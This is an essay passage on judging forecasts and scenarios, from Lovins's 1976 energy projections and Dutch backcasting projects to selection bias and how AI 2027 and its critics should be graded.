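Neither comparison tests the prediction that made the book famous. The runs stay close together until about 2020, so data from before then can't show which one the world is following. The toy model of AI research has the same problem, because acceleration and slowdown look alike for the first few doublings. The data do show that growth continued roughly as the MIT team assumed, but many of their critics expected that too.

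Lovins's soft energy path of 1976 can be tested more clearly, because it gave figures for the year 2000. The US used about 99 quadrillion British thermal units of primary energy in 2000. Lovins's figure was within about 5 percent of this, while most official projections were at least 30 percent too high. The country had 104 working nuclear reactors, less than a quarter of the lowest number planners thought it would need.

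He was much less successful on where the energy would come from. In his sketch, small-scale and renewable sources supplied roughly a third of American energy by 2000. Renewables actually supplied about 6 percent, mostly from large dams and burning wood, and fossil fuels still supplied around 85 percent. Demand also stayed roughly level over the next two decades instead of declining as he had proposed.

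Lovins was describing a path the country could choose, so the missing solar panels and windmills don't refute him. The result for total demand is more informative, because it refutes the planners' view that a growing economy would need far more energy and shows that low demand did not require a switch to soft sources. More efficient machines helped keep demand low, as Lovins had argued, but so did high prices and a shift from heavy industry to services. A grader who looked only at total demand would give his account of the energy system too much credit, much as the arrival of AI agents in 2025 could hide Kokotajlo's mistake about how developers would train them.

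### Whether backcasts influenced anyone

People who commission a backcast usually hope it will change what others do, so its influence is a better test than its accuracy. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011), in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting*, revisited three Dutch projects from the 1990s, five to ten years after they ended. The projects on new protein foods and on combining several uses of the same land had led to substantial further work by researchers, companies and government. The third, on household food, had led to little.

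Even the two successes changed small areas of research and practice, not the whole Dutch food system or countryside. It is also hard to know how much would have happened anyway, since companies that join a workshop on meat substitutes may already be planning to develop them. To separate the effect of the backcast from the participants' existing interests, researchers would need to follow similar groups that never held one.

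### Selection of the successes

People remember Shell's oil scenarios because there was an oil crisis, and few can name the company's other scenarios. Likewise, hardly anyone now discusses the other scenarios from the workshop that led to "What 2026 Looks Like".

Suppose 100 people write scenarios. Ten are skilled and each has a 50 percent chance of being broadly right, while the other 90 each have a 5 percent chance. On average, five skilled writers and between four and five lucky ones will succeed, and more than 90 will fail. Someone who hears only about the successes will think scenarios are nearly always right. Still, a success raises the chance that a writer is skilled from 10 percent to a little over 50.

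Selection bias affects the record of AI 2027 less, because the scenario was famous before anyone could check it. Kokotajlo's reputation rested partly on the success of his earlier scenario, so readers should have expected AI 2027 to do somewhat worse. Events have moved at roughly three-quarters of the pace it predicted, which is therefore better evidence of his skill than the earlier scenario's success.

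Selection can also happen within a single scenario, when graders decide which sentences count as predictions. In the grading of "What 2026 Looks Like", an AI model found two predictions that the human grader had missed. Authors could avoid this problem by listing their predictions, and how to measure each one, when they publish.

### Scenarios that change events

A well-known scenario can also affect the events it describes. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. If such warnings persuaded Congress to slow AI development, the "race" ending of AI 2027 would not happen, and a grader would mark it wrong even though the warning had worked.

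A scenario could also have the opposite effect. The AI critic Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, argues that such stories give more power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI. This is plausible, since a president who believes China is about to take the lead might well demand more speed. But before AI 2027 came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so the scenario did not start the race.

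Marcus also wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. By November 2026 Kokotajlo again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. How accurate the scenario and its critics seem can therefore depend on the month in which someone grades them.

A scenario probably influences some of the outcomes it predicts more than others. It is unlikely to have changed how well AI models score on coding tests, but it could affect laws, treaties and how much companies spend on security. Graders should look for evidence that the people making those decisions read the scenario and changed their plans because of it.

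The AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown prompted by a warning would not prove them wrong. But if governments impose a pause, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the years after it.
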